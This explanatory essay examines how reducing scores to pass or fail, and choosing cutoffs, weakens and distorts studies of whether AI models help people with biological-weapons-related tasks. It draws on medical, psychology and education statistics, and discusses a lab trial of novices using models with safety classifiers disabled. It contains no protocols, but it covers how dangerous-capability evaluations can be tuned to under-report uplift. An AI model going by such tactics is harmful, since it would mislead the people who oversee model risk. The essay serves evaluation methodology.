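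Suppose a developer announces before a study that it will strengthen its safeguards if at least 10 of 50 participants score 8 or more. Outsiders can easily check whether enough participants did, and the developer will find it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. This matters because the company running the evaluation usually also wants to release the model. Developers make similar advance commitments in their safety policies.

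A rule about the mean, such as acting if the model raises the average score by at least 1 point, would work just as well as a rule about the pass rate. Both are useful because the developer commits to them before seeing the data. The pass-rate rule also needs a cutoff, and a developer that hasn't fixed it in advance can pick a convenient one. The same concern is a reason to publish the scores, because outsiders who see only passes and fails can't check whether a slightly different cutoff would have changed the result.

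Some researchers defend dichotomisation as a stricter test. They argue that an effect must be strong if it remains significant after they discard so much information. MacCallum and colleagues reply that the same reasoning would favour small samples and unreliable measurements. They also found that dichotomising does not always make a test stricter, because in a small sample chance can make an effect look larger afterwards.

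### Ease of communication

A policymaker may not know how to interpret a rise of 0.88 points in mean accuracy, but will understand that 4% of experts passed without the model and 16% passed with it. Farrington and Loeber gave the same reason for dichotomising, that a wide audience can easily understand the findings. This is a good reason for reporting a pass rate beside the full scores, but a weak one for choosing the main test, because readers do not see the calculations behind a result.

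Preacher and Rucker (2002), in *Dumbing it down*, give three reasons why researchers oversimplify: they believe readers won't understand the best method, a simple method suits their hypothesis better, or they don't know a more appropriate one. A simple figure can also mislead, as the 4% does when readers don't know that it represents a single person.

Researchers can reduce this risk by reporting several cutoffs. *Responder analysis for neuropathic impairment and quality-of-life assessment* does this for a trial of inotersen, a drug for an inherited disease that damages the nerves. Depending on the cutoff, 64% to 86% of patients on the drug counted as responders on a scale of nerve damage, compared with 27% to 46% on placebo. The difference was significant at every cutoff, so readers get a simple result and can see that it doesn't depend on a single cutoff.

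### The dispute over median splits

The psychologists DeCoster, Iselin and Gallucci (2009) examined many of these justifications in *A Conceptual and Empirical Examination of Justifications for Dichotomization*. They asked 66 researchers who had published work with dichotomised variables why they had dichotomised them, and asked 53 authors from the journal *Psychological Methods* when dichotomised data might perform better. They then tested many of the answers with simulations. The original scores did better in most situations. In some, the dichotomised data performed equally well or better, but never substantially better. For justifications that were not suited to simulation, they found persuasive arguments for using other techniques.

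Iselin, Gallucci and DeCoster (2013), in *Reconciling questions about dichotomizing variables in criminal justice research*, examined 126 articles that cited Farrington and Loeber in support of dichotomizing. The articles gave 191 reasons in total, very few of which were supported by evidence or theory.

In 2015 the *Journal of Consumer Psychology* published a dispute about the median split, which divides people into those above and below the median on some measure. For example, a researcher might divide participants into high and low self-esteem groups before testing how an advertisement affects each. Critics had warned that the practice could create false findings. Iacobucci and colleagues simulated 375 combinations of sample size and correlation, drawing 10,000 samples for each. They concluded that a median split is acceptable when the split variable is uncorrelated with the other explanatory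 variables, as it should be when researchers randomly assign people to those other conditions. In their simulations, splitting a variable still made its effect look weaker.

*Median splits, Type II errors, and false–positive consumer psychology* (McClelland, Lynch and colleagues, 2015) disputed the arguments and reported technical errors in the simulations. *A researcher's guide to regression, discretization, and median splits of continuous variables* (Rucker, McShane and Preacher, 2015) recommended keeping the full scale even when the variables are uncorrelated. Iacobucci and colleagues replied in *The median split* (2015) that neither response threatened their findings. As a compromise for researchers who want a simple comparison, the blog post *Beyond the median split* proposes dividing people into three groups and comparing the top with the bottom, but says that keeping the original values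 is still the most efficient choice.

Even if Iacobucci and colleagues are right, their defence doesn't apply to OpenAI's threshold analysis, which split the outcome, in this case the score. They defended splitting an explanatory variable, something that might influence the outcome. In an uplift study, the main explanatory variable is whether a person has the model, which already has only two values.

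Iacobucci and colleagues' reply to the problem of lost statistical power also fits AI evaluations badly. They argued that researchers can recruit more people, and that missed effects pose no material risk to science because journals don't publish studies that find no effect. But OpenAI could not easily have recruited more people, and developers do publish non-significant results, which readers may take as evidence of safety.

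## What is lost when scores are cut in two

With a cutoff of 8, an average mark of 7.9 counts the same as a 2 but differently from an 8.0. MacCallum and colleagues illustrate this with four people, A, B, C and D, spaced along a scale that an analyst cuts between B and C. B is closer to C than to A, but the cut makes B equal to A and different from C. It also makes the gap between B and C equal to the much larger gap between A and D.

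A cutoff also hides any change in score that doesn't cross it. When a model improves everyone's score slightly, only the people who were just below the cutoff raise the pass rate. The fewer of them there are, the less it rises.

### How much information a pass rate keeps

The loss is easy to calculate if scores follow a normal distribution and the model raises everyone's score by the same small amount, d, measured in standard deviations. The cutoff is c standard deviations from the group's mean, and p is the pass rate. The height of the normal curve at the cutoff, φ(c), is 0.40 when the cutoff is at the mean and 0.18 when only 10% of people pass.

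The calculation compares how far the mean and the pass rate move with how much each varies by chance:

1. The mean rises by d. The pass rate rises by about d × φ(c), the share of people who were less than d below the cutoff.
2. In a group of n people, the typical chance error is 1/√n for the mean and √(p(1 − p)/n) for the pass rate.
3. Dividing each rise by its chance error gives d√n for the mean and d√n × φ(c)/√(p(1 − p)) for the pass rate.
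4. Doubling either of these ratios takes four times as many people, so squaring them turns the comparison into numbers of people. The pass rate therefore carries φ(c)²/[p(1 − p)] of the information in the mean.

Comparing two groups increases both chance errors by the same factor, so this fraction doesn't change.

| Pass rate | Information kept | Sample needed to match the mean | Number of full scores worth the same as 25 passes and fails |
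|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 1.6 times as large | 16 |
| 25% | 54% | 1.9 times as large | 13 |
| 10% | 34% | 2.9 times as large | 9 |
| 4% | 19% | 5.2 times as large | 5 |
| 1% | 7% | 14 times as large | 2 |

A cut in the middle loses the least, but it still requires 57% more people, somewhat above the minimum of 40% that Senn gave. The loss grows in the same way whether passes or fails become rarer, so a test that 90% of people pass loses as much as one that 10% pass.

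For larger effects, the pass rate to look up is roughly midway between the two groups' rates. On the OpenAI task, 4% of experts passed without GPT-4 and 16% passed with it, so the midpoint is 10%. If the scores were roughly normal, pass-or-fail results from 25 experts in each group provided about as much information as full scores from 9 experts in each group would have.

Reducing scores to pass or fail also means that a study needs more participants. Suppose a model raises people's scores by half a standard deviation, which increases the pass rate from 10% to about 22%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement with a one-sided test at the 0.05 level, a researcher needs about 50 people in each group when comparing mean scores and about 117 when comparing pass rates.

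### When the formula fails

Real scores are never exactly normal, and the shape of their distribution can affect how much information a cut loses. If scores are spread evenly between a lowest and a highest value, a cut in the middle keeps only a third of the information in the mean. If nearly everyone scores either 1 or 9, a cut at 5 loses almost nothing. OpenAI's rubric could have pushed scores somewhat towards two such clusters, because a person who missed an early step got no credit for later ones.

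For some distributions, a pass rate is even more informative than the mean. The double exponential distribution has a sharper peak and longer tails than the normal, and a few extreme values make the sample mean erratic. A cut at the median then provides twice as much information about a shift as the mean does. Extreme values are more likely in measurements without an upper limit, such as the time a task takes, than in marks out of 10. They are a good reason not to rely on the mean, but methods based on the order of the scores are also little affected by them and don't need a cutoff.

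The formula also assumes that the standard deviation is known. An analyst can estimate it from full scores with little loss of precision, but not from passes and fails alone. If the pass rate rises from 10% to 20%, for example, everyone may have improved by 0.44 standard deviations, or the mean may have stayed the same while the spread of scores grew by about half.

The assumption that everyone gains equally also matters. As earlier examples showed, a pass rate can miss an improvement that leaves scores below the cutoff, but it can be more sensitive than the mean when a few people do extremely well.

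The formula relies on an approximation that works poorly when there are few passes. In a group of 25 with a true pass rate of 4%, there is a 36% chance that nobody passes. Exact tests remain valid in such cases, but they are conservative, so the loss of power is usually worse than the table shows. The formula is also meant for cutoffs fixed before the analyst sees any scores. An analyst who picks the cutoff afterwards also risks finding effects that don't exist.

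### Evidence from psychology and medicine

Jacob Cohen calculated the loss for correlations in *The cost of dichotomization* (1983). If a researcher splits one of two normally distributed variables at its mean, the share of variation that one variable explains in the other falls to about 64% of its original value (top row of the table). Cohen estimated that, under representative conditions, splitting one variable reduces statistical power as much as discarding 38% of the cases, and splitting both reduces it as much as discarding 60%. He added that the losses might not be quite so large in real data.

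MacCallum and colleagues point out that Cohen was wrong to assume that the second split weakens a correlation by the same factor as the first. The correct formula gives a slightly smaller loss. For a true correlation of 0.4, Cohen's method gives 0.25 after both splits and the correct formula gives 0.26. The difference becomes substantial only when the original correlation is strong.

They also simulated a single sample of 50 people from a population with a true correlation of 0.4. On the full scales, the sample correlation was 0.30, with a p-value of 0.03. After they split one variable at its median, the correlation fell to 0.21 and the p-value rose to 0.15. After they split both, the correlation was 0.06, with a p-value of 0.78. Across studies with this sample size and true correlation, splitting one variable reduces power from 84% to 63%, the same as a study of 32 people using the full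 scales. Splitting both reduces it to 45%.

Splitting a variable in two can make an effect look stronger by chance, and this is common in small samples. When the true correlation was 0.3 and the sample size was 50, splitting one variable made the observed correlation stronger in 24% of 10,000 simulated samples. With a true correlation of 0.1, it did so in 41%. A clearer effect after a split is therefore weak evidence that the split was appropriate.

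Researchers have split scores this way despite these costs. MacCallum and colleagues found at least one such split in 110 of 958 articles that three leading psychology journals published from 1998 to 2000. Only about a fifth of the cases came with any justification.

Medical statisticians Altman and Royston (2006) reached similar conclusions in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*. They compare a median split to throwing away a third of the data, and note that studies already tend to be too small. They add that using only two groups hides any curve in a relationship. For example, if an outcome is worst at both ends of a scale and best in the middle, comparing the upper half with the lower half may show no difference.

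Dividing scores into more than two groups reduces the loss. Altman and Royston say the loss can be quite small with four or five groups. For a small shift in normally distributed scores, two equal groups keep about 64% of the information, four keep about 86% and five keep about 90%. A ten-point scale loses very little if people use most of the points.

In *Dichotomizing continuous predictors in multiple regression* (2006), Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei describe another problem, which arises when researchers adjust for differences between people. Suppose people who choose to use an AI model tend to have more laboratory experience than those who don't. If a researcher adjusts for this by labelling everyone a novice or an expert, the AI model's users might still be more experienced within each label, and the researcher could mistake the effect of their experience for an effect of the AI model.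 Random assignment prevents this bias on average, but a crude label still explains less of the variation in scores than a full measure of experience would. In data from a trial in primary biliary cirrhosis, a liver disease, a statistical model that used the full range of blood bilirubin levels explained 31% more of the variation than one that split them at the median.

Most of this work is about splitting explanatory variables, whereas OpenAI's threshold analysis split the outcome. Splitting the outcome also reduces power, because a correlation is the same whichever variable a researcher treats as the outcome. When the relationship is weak, splitting either variable at the same point loses the same amount of power.

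The blog post *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information* (2026) describes an analysis of 21,435 randomised trials in Cochrane's database of medical reviews. About two-thirds had a two-valued outcome and the rest had a numerical one. The trials with two-valued outcomes had more participants on average, yet their estimates were less precise and fewer of their results were statistically significant. According to the analysis, researchers recruit more people to compensate for the lost information, but not enough.

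This is weaker evidence than the formula about the effect of cutting scores, because the two kinds of trial may have studied different treatments and effects, and many two-valued outcomes, such as death, don't come from a graded score. But the pattern fits the theory, and it suggests that researchers often underestimate how many people they need for trials with two-valued outcomes.

### A laboratory trial that few people completed

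The problem is severe in laboratory studies of uplift, because novices rarely finish difficult laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate.

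The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. Everyone received the goal of each task but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

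The main outcome, which Hong and colleagues registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%).

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and models | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
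| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

The intervals become much wider as success becomes rarer. For measuring liquids, the data rule out more than a modest change in either direction, but for measuring RNA, models could have nearly halved the success rate or more than quadrupled it.

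Growing cells had the success rate closest to half and came closest to a significant difference (p = 0.059). The difference was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions. The higher success rate made a difference easier to detect, but the models may also have been more useful for this task. In the transcripts, participants readily got step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but models often gave them wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA.

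Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates on the core tasks of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, much higher than the actual rates. They calculated that about 75 people in each group would give the study 90% power to detect that difference. Specialists and experienced forecasters, surveyed separately, predicted 12% and 27%. Five people finished without models, so 13 of the 77 people with models would have had to finish for the result to reach significance.

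The researchers calculated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. If the success rate started at 6.6%, doubling the odds would raise it to about 12%, and tripling them would raise it to about 17%. A trial would need about 250 people in each group, each working in a laboratory for eight weeks, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate itself.

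The formula gives a rough idea of how much information was lost by recording only a rare outcome. If a normally distributed level of skill determined who finished, pass-or-fail results with a pass rate of about 6% would keep a quarter of the information in a full measure of that skill. The trial's 76 or 77 people per group would then provide as much information as about 19 people measured in full. No such measure existed, so this is only an illustration, but it helps explain why the largest trial of its kind produced such an uncertain result.

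The 95% confidence interval for the difference in completion runs from 9.9 percentage points in favour of the internet alone to 6.9 points in favour of models, which excludes the 21.6-point rise that the researchers had planned for. In relative terms, however, they had planned for models to slightly more than double the success rate, and the data are still compatible with a doubling. The trial is therefore good evidence that models available in mid-2025 did not enable a large share of novices to finish the core tasks in eight weeks, but it does little to establish whether they doubled a small chance of success.

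Given this distinction, the paper's conclusion that models "did not substantially increase" completion is sound if "substantially" means many more successes per hundred novices, but not if a doubling from a low rate would count as substantial. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the low rates limit what the main result can show.

The choice of outcome was still reasonable, since a person who can do only part of the work cannot make a virus. But the right outcome for judging harm can be too rare for a study of this size.

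Some of the passes also depended on cutoffs applied to graded measurements. To pass the virus production task, a sample had to contain a minimum concentration of viral genomes. After the study, but before they knew who had been in which group, the researchers lowered this minimum to a fifth of its original value because participants had received too little material to reach it. They matched the new minimum to what their own staff could achieve.

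### Partial progress and the pooled estimate

Hong and colleagues also looked at how far people got. They divided four of the tasks into steps, and a larger share of the group with AI access succeeded at 21 of the 22 steps they monitored. The exception was the final step of assembling DNA. A statistical model using all the steps estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that access to AI helped people get further.

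This suggests a benefit that the final passes and fails concealed, but the figure of 21 out of 22 makes it look stronger than it is. Nobody can reach a late step without completing the earlier ones, so a group that starts ahead will tend to stay ahead. The earliest steps, such as starting a task or requesting any materials, correct or not, also required little skill. People with models submitted their first requests for DNA materials sooner, but requested the correct materials at about the same rate as everyone else. Some of the extra progress may therefore come from models helping people get started rather than making them more competent. The researchers treated the analysis as exploratory.

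They also combined the passes and fails from all five tasks in a Bayesian analysis, which starts with a range of plausible effects and updates it with the data. The analysis allowed for differences in people's skill and treated AI's effects on the five tasks as related, so each task's results influenced the estimates for the others. They estimated that access to models multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Given the analysis's assumptions, the true ratio has a 95% probability of lying in that range and about an 86% probability of being above 1.

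The same analysis put the ratio for completing all three core tasks at 1.32, although slightly fewer people with models had actually completed them. The estimate was above 1 because people with models did better on most of the individual tasks. Using those results is sensible when only nine people finished all three tasks, but the estimate then depends on how far a benefit in one task, such as growing cells, is evidence of a benefit in another, such as assembling DNA, where people with models did worse.

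There are other reasons not to treat 1.4 as the true answer. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it is less protected than the main test against favourable choices. They got broadly similar pooled estimates from three other versions of the statistical model, so the result is less likely to depend on one version. But the interval still includes both no effect and a moderate harm. The "typical" task is also extrapolated from only five tasks, which differed greatly in difficulty and in how well models could help.

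Hong and colleagues conclude that the average uplift per task was probably modest and that the data exclude an uplift of more than 2.6 times. This limit counts against claims of a tenfold uplift. It is less reassuring to someone who thinks that doubling a novice's chance of completing a dangerous step would matter, because the analysis does not rule out a doubling.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) tries to explain the low success rates. It reports an analysis of the participants' transcripts by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND. Models had often given incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. The paper also contrasts a mid-2025 model, which recommended the wrong DNA fragments and assembly method, with a 2026 model that recommended the correct ones. The passes and fails alone could not have revealed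 that bad advice was part of the problem. Because the newer model gave better advice, the trial is a weak guide to what newer models would do, but only another trial could show whether better advice would lead to more completed work.

Novices have gained far more on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), the source of the fourfold improvement in accuracy cited earlier, compared novices with and without models on eight sets of tasks related to biosecurity. Novices with models outperformed experts who had only the internet on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models.

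The lower end of that study's confidence interval, 2.6 times, is about the same as the upper end of the laboratory trial's credible interval. The difference in precision may be partly due to how the studies measured success, since accuracy over a set of questions is a graded score, while completing a laboratory sequence is a single pass or fail. That doesn't explain why the estimated uplift was so much larger in the study that used questions. The studies also differed in their tasks, participants and models, and only the laboratory work required participants to keep cells alive.

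## How the choice of cutoff changes the result

A cutoff can change how large an effect looks, as well as how easy it is to detect. In an invented study, people with only the internet score 5 on average, and people who also have a model score 5.88. The rise of 0.88 comes from the experts in OpenAI's study, and the other numbers are made up. Scores in both groups follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2. The calculation ignores the maximum score of 10.

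| Cutoff | Pass rate, internet only | Pass rate, internet and model | Difference | Ratio | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 15.9% | 28.8% | 13 points | 1.8 | 126 |
| 8 | 6.7% | 14.5% | 8 points | 2.2 | 190 |
| 9 | 2.3% | 5.9% | 4 points | 2.6 | 360 |

The last column shows the number of people a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a one-sided test at the 0.05 level. A study comparing the means would need about 65 in each group.

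The model helps everyone by the same amount in every row, but the difference in pass rates is more than three times as large at a cutoff of 7 as at 9. The ratio of pass rates, however, is larger at 9. At that cutoff, a developer could truthfully report that the model raised the pass rate by only 4 percentage points, and a critic that it made people 2.6 times as likely to pass.

### Why the difference falls and the ratio rises

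The extra passes come from people who would have scored just below the cutoff. With a cutoff of 7, these are the people who would have scored between 6.12 and 7, about 13% of the group. With a cutoff of 9, they are the people who would have scored between 8.12 and 9, only about 4% of the group, because scores that far above the mean are rarer.

The ratio depends on how many extra passes there are for each person who would have passed anyway. In a group of 1,000 people, 159 would pass a cutoff of 7 without the model, and the model adds 129 more. If the cutoff is 9, the model adds only 37 passes, but just 23 people would have passed without it. Both numbers fall as the cutoff rises, but the number who would pass without the model falls faster because a normal distribution thins out very quickly at the top.

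With other distributions, the ratio may not grow with the cutoff. If half as many people reached 8 as reached 7, half as many reached 9 as reached 8, and so on, the ratio would be the same at each of those cutoffs. If very high scores were more common than that, the ratio could fall as the cutoff rose. A ratio that grows with the cutoff is therefore not evidence that the model helps most with the best answers.

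The ratio also depends on whether the analyst counts passes or failures. With a cutoff of 3, the model raises the pass rate from 84% to 93%, a ratio of only 1.1, but cuts the failure rate by more than half, from 16% to 7%. Publishing both groups' pass rates avoids most of this confusion because readers can work out the difference and the ratio themselves.

### Proficiency in American schools

Education researchers faced the same problem on a much larger scale. The No Child Left Behind Act, a US law signed in 2002, required each state to report the share of pupils who were "proficient" in reading and mathematics, and each state chose its own cutoff. Ho (2008) argued in *The problem with "proficiency"* that this share gives a distorted picture of trends in scores, gaps between groups of pupils, and changes in those gaps.

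Suppose two groups of pupils have mean scores of 6 and 4, each with a standard deviation of 2. Over several years, every pupil improves by 0.88 points, so the gap between the means stays at 2 points.

| Cutoff for "proficient" | Pass rates before | Gap before | Pass rates after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 31% and 7% | 24 points | 48% and 14% | 33 points |
| 3 | 93% and 69% | 24 points | 97% and 83% | 15 points |

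The gap did not change, but a state with a cutoff of 7 would report that it had widened, because more pupils in the stronger group than in the weaker one were just below the cutoff. With a cutoff of 3, the reverse was true, and a state would report that the gap had narrowed.

Trends can mislead in the same way. If a group's mean score starts at 5 and the cutoff is 8, a 0.88-point rise in the mean adds 8 percentage points to the pass rate. A second rise of the same size adds 12, which looks like faster progress.

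The choice of cutoff can distort a comparison of how much a model helps experts and students. If the model raises both groups' scores by the same amount, the group that starts closer to the cutoff gains more passes. A larger rise in the experts' pass rate would therefore not prove that the model helps experts more.

Ho also criticised the incentives, since a school that wants a higher proficiency rate gains most from helping pupils close to the cutoff. A developer that judged a model by how many answers scored at least 8 could have a similar incentive. By making the model slightly less helpful, it could lower many answers from 8 to 7 and report a large drop in passes, even though the danger had changed only slightly.

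### Cutoffs chosen after seeing the scores

Cancer researchers studying whether a tumour measurement could predict how long patients would survive often chose the cutoff after seeing the data. They tried each observed value as a cutoff, tested whether survival differed between patients above and below it, and called the cutoff with the smallest p-value "optimal".

In *Dangers of Using "Optimal" Cutpoints in the Evaluation of Prognostic Factors*, Altman, Lausen and colleagues (1994) worked out how choosing the cutoff with the smallest p-value affects the error rate. Altman (1998) later summarised the result in *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints*, reporting that the method produces false positives about 40% of the time instead of 5%. The smallest p-value has to be about 0.002 to provide the evidence that a p-value of 0.05 normally would.

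The 1994 paper also has a formula for correcting such results, which Chalkidou, O'Doherty and Marsden (2015), in *False Discovery Rates in PET and CT Studies with Texture Features*, reproduce. If the search leaves out the lowest and highest 10% of values, and P is the smallest p-value it finds, the corrected value is

−1.63 × P × (1 + 2.35 × ln P).

A p-value of 0.05 becomes 0.49 after correction, so searching for a cutoff would produce a p-value that low about half the time by chance. Altman applied the correction to a breast cancer study that had reported p-values of 0.0028 and 0.0224 for two tumour measurements, and they rose to 0.06 and 0.29.

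Holländer, Sauerbrei and Schumacher, in *Estimating the Effect of a Prognostic or Risk Factor*, used data from 109 breast cancer patients to demonstrate the problem. They randomly reassigned the patients' tumour measurements, which removed any real link with survival, and then searched for the best cutoff. They did this 100 times and got a significant result 44 times. After correction, 5 results were significant, as expected by chance.

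The search also exaggerated the size of the effect. In the shuffled data the true effect was zero, yet none of the 100 uncorrected estimates was close to zero. In the original data, patients above the best cutoff had an estimated 2.4 times the risk of relapse, death or another cancer, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 4.4. After Holländer and colleagues corrected for the search, the estimate was 2.1 and the interval ran from 0.7 to 6.0, which includes the possibility of no difference in risk.

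Cutoffs found this way also tend to differ from study to study, which makes the results hard to combine. The statistician Frank Harrell, in a list of objections to cutoffs on the website of Vanderbilt University's medical centre, cites a count of 19 different cutoffs in the literature for that same tumour measurement.

An AI evaluator who marks answers out of 10 has fewer cutoffs to try, so the false-positive rate rises less. If the invented study were large and there were no real effect, an analyst who tested cutoffs of 7, 8 and 9 and reported only the best result would find a significant improvement about 12% of the time instead of 5%. OpenAI reduced this risk by publishing its results for every cutoff from 7 to 10.

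A developer that hopes to find no uplift might instead be tempted to choose 9, where the invented study needs more than five times as many people as a comparison of means does to detect the same uplift. Altman's correction doesn't prevent this, because it protects only against false alarms. Fixing the cutoff before the study stops researchers from choosing it to get either result. If they don't know enough to fix it in advance, they can choose it with one set of participants and test it on another. Chalkidou and colleagues reviewed 15 cancer-imaging studies and found that only 3 checked their findings on separate data or by leaving out one patient at a time.

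### The score at which a task succeeds

The best reason for a cutoff is that it separates answers that work from those that don't. Evaluators could test this by writing a harmless version of a task, collecting answers with a range of scores, and asking other people to follow them in the laboratory. If nearly all the answers scoring 7 failed and most of those scoring 8 succeeded, a cutoff of 8 would have a sound basis.

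The success rate might instead rise gradually, from perhaps 20% for answers scoring 6 to 35% at 7 and 50% at 8. Harrell objects that cutoffs assume a sudden change at the boundary, and here there would be none. Someone would have to decide what chance of success was too high, then set the cutoff at the matching score.

Harrell also points out that the best cutoff for one measurement depends on the others. An experienced biologist might fill the gaps in an answer that scored 6, while a novice might need a 9 or 10 to get the same result. It is therefore hard to defend a single cutoff of 8 as the mark of success for both experts and students.

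When a project has several stages, evaluators must also decide whether a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. In *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, Zieky and Perie give the example of a pupil who scores 20 in geometry, where the cutoff is 26, and 36 in algebra, where it is 30. The pupil fails if each subject has its own cutoff but passes if only the total counts. They say this kind of compensation makes sense in many school subjects, but a test of English shouldn't let good reading make up for an inability to speak.

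The stages of creating a biological threat are more like the English test, because excellent work at one stage can't make up for failure at another. This is a reason to set a separate cutoff for each stage. But the least reliable score then determines who passes. A group of attackers could also divide the stages among themselves, so no single member would have to pass them all.

### Expert judgement and the Angoff method

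Examiners who don't know which score means success often ask experts. The Angoff method, named after the American testing researcher William Angoff, is a common way of turning their opinions into a pass mark:

1. The organisers choose judges who know the subject and the kind of people who take the test.
2. The judges describe a borderline candidate, someone who only just deserves to pass.
3. They practise on sample questions.
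4. For each question, every judge estimates the probability that the borderline candidate would answer correctly. If the question has a graded answer, they estimate the candidate's score instead.
5. The organisers average the estimates for each question and add up the averages. If the averages for four questions are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the borderline candidate should get 2.4 right, so the pass mark is 60%.

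In modified versions, the judges see one another's estimates, discuss them and then revise their own. Some organisers also tell them how real candidates did on each question.

The method gives a documented reason for a pass mark, but another panel might produce a different mark. In *Standard setting for dental knowledge tests* (2025), Ho, Abu Kassim and colleagues tested this at a dental school in Malaysia. They divided 12 lecturers into two panels of six, matched for experience, gender and specialism, and gave both the same training and the same final-year exam. The panels met in separate rooms and made three rounds of estimates.

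For 20 multiple-choice questions, one panel's median pass mark was 49.75% and the other's was 66.13%. A student who scored 60% would have passed under the first panel and failed under the second. For 10 short-answer questions, the medians were 51.75% and 58%. This difference was not statistically significant, but with only six judges in each panel, that is weak evidence that the panels agreed.

Within each panel, the judges' ratings of the multiple-choice questions were consistent with one another, and one panel's ratings alone would have shown little sign of a problem. Discussion tends to bring people's estimates closer together, so agreement within a panel doesn't show that a second panel would give similar ratings.

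If two panels disagreed by as much about OpenAI's ten-point scale, one might choose a cutoff of 7 and the other 8.6. In the invented study, the model would raise the pass rate by 13 percentage points with a cutoff of 7 and by 5 points with a cutoff of 8.6.

Other panels have agreed much more closely. Ho and colleagues cite a study of nine licensing exams for teachers, in which pairs of panels, each with 14 to 23 judges, set nearly the same pass marks. In some earlier studies that found agreement, the judges, unlike the Malaysian ones, knew how difficult real candidates had found each question. This information can help judges make realistic estimates, but they can also rely on it instead of their own judgement. In one experiment that Ho and colleagues describe, judges changed their estimates significantly to fit the data they received, even when the researchers had manipulated it.

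Larger panels and longer tests give more stable pass marks. Zieky and Perie recommend 10 to 15 judges. *Insights into the Angoff method*, a simulation study, suggests that 15 judges are enough for an exam with at least 80 multiple-choice questions, but that a test with 10 items needs about 30. OpenAI's study had five tasks, fewer than either of these tests.

The method would also be harder to use for dangerous capabilities. A lecturer has taught many borderline students, but a biosecurity expert has probably never met anyone who could barely create a biological weapon. Judges could instead imagine someone who can barely complete a similar but harmless procedure, and evaluators could test such people to check the judges' estimates.

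Zieky and Perie say that a cutoff expresses the opinions of the people who set it, so even a well-run panel has no "true" cutoff to find. They also treat a panel's result as provisional, since policymakers may move it if they consider one kind of error worse than the other. *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* likewise says that a pass mark has no gold standard and depends on the method and the panel.

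The usual alternative is to set the pass mark by how candidates compare with one another, for example by failing everyone more than one standard deviation below the mean. *Standard setting* compared this approach with the Angoff method and found that the pass rates differed considerably. A relative pass mark is poorly suited to a safety test because it would label some people's answers dangerous and others safe even if all the answers were useless or all of them would work.

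### Human baselines

Evaluators often use a human baseline, the score that a particular group of people achieves on the same test as the model, instead of setting their own pass mark. A baseline seems more objective than expert judgement, but evaluators still have to decide which people to test, which of their scores to use, and what tools to allow them.

OpenAI's tests of o1-preview, a model it released in September 2024, show how much these decisions matter. OpenAI said the model could not meaningfully help novices create biological weapons, because they would also need hands-on laboratory skills. If OpenAI had found that the model could give such help, its safety policy at the time would have required extra safeguards before release. OpenAI was still developing a laboratory test, so it relied on three multiple-choice tests instead.

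Luca Righetti, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, argued that these tests could support OpenAI's claim only if they were clearly easier than helping a novice and the model clearly failed them. He compared the model's scores with those of human experts where he could find them:

| Test | o1-preview | Human experts | Experts' tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA (finding errors in laboratory instructions) | 74.5% before training finished, 81% after | About 79% | Internet |
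| Tacit knowledge (details that papers often leave out) | 69.1% before training finished | Not reported | Not reported |
| Cloning Scenarios (planning how to copy and join DNA) | 39.4% before training finished | About 60% | Specialised DNA software |

On ProtocolQA, the nearly finished version of o1-preview scored below the baseline, which was the experts' mean score, and the finished version scored above it. OpenAI reported both of the model's scores but not the experts' mean, which Righetti took from the researchers who created the test.

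Without an expert score for the tacit knowledge test, nobody could tell whether 69% was a pass or a fail. Difficult tests often contain faulty questions, so the best possible score may also be well below 100%. Righetti cites GPQA, a test of graduate-level science in which only 74% of the questions had uncontroversially correct answers. If the tacit knowledge test had similar flaws, 69% could match an expert's score.

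Only Cloning Scenarios showed a clear gap, and on that test the experts could use specialised software and typically spent 10 to 60 minutes on a question. The model had no such software and had to solve each problem in one attempt. The difference in tools may not explain the whole gap, since the US AI Safety Institute later gave o1-preview and other models some DNA tools and found no clear effect on their scores. The test also had only 41 questions, so a score of 39.4% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

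A model's own score may also be the wrong one to compare with a baseline. On an earlier test with long written answers, novices scored 20–30% with the internet and 50–70% with GPT-4o, according to figures Righetti collected from OpenAI's reports. GPT-4o alone scored about 0% in a later report, though OpenAI may have changed the questions or scoring. If the figures are comparable, a model that fails a test by itself can still help a person pass it.

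Righetti concluded that the published results couldn't settle whether o1-preview could help novices make weapons. He credited OpenAI with reporting enough detail for outsiders to check.

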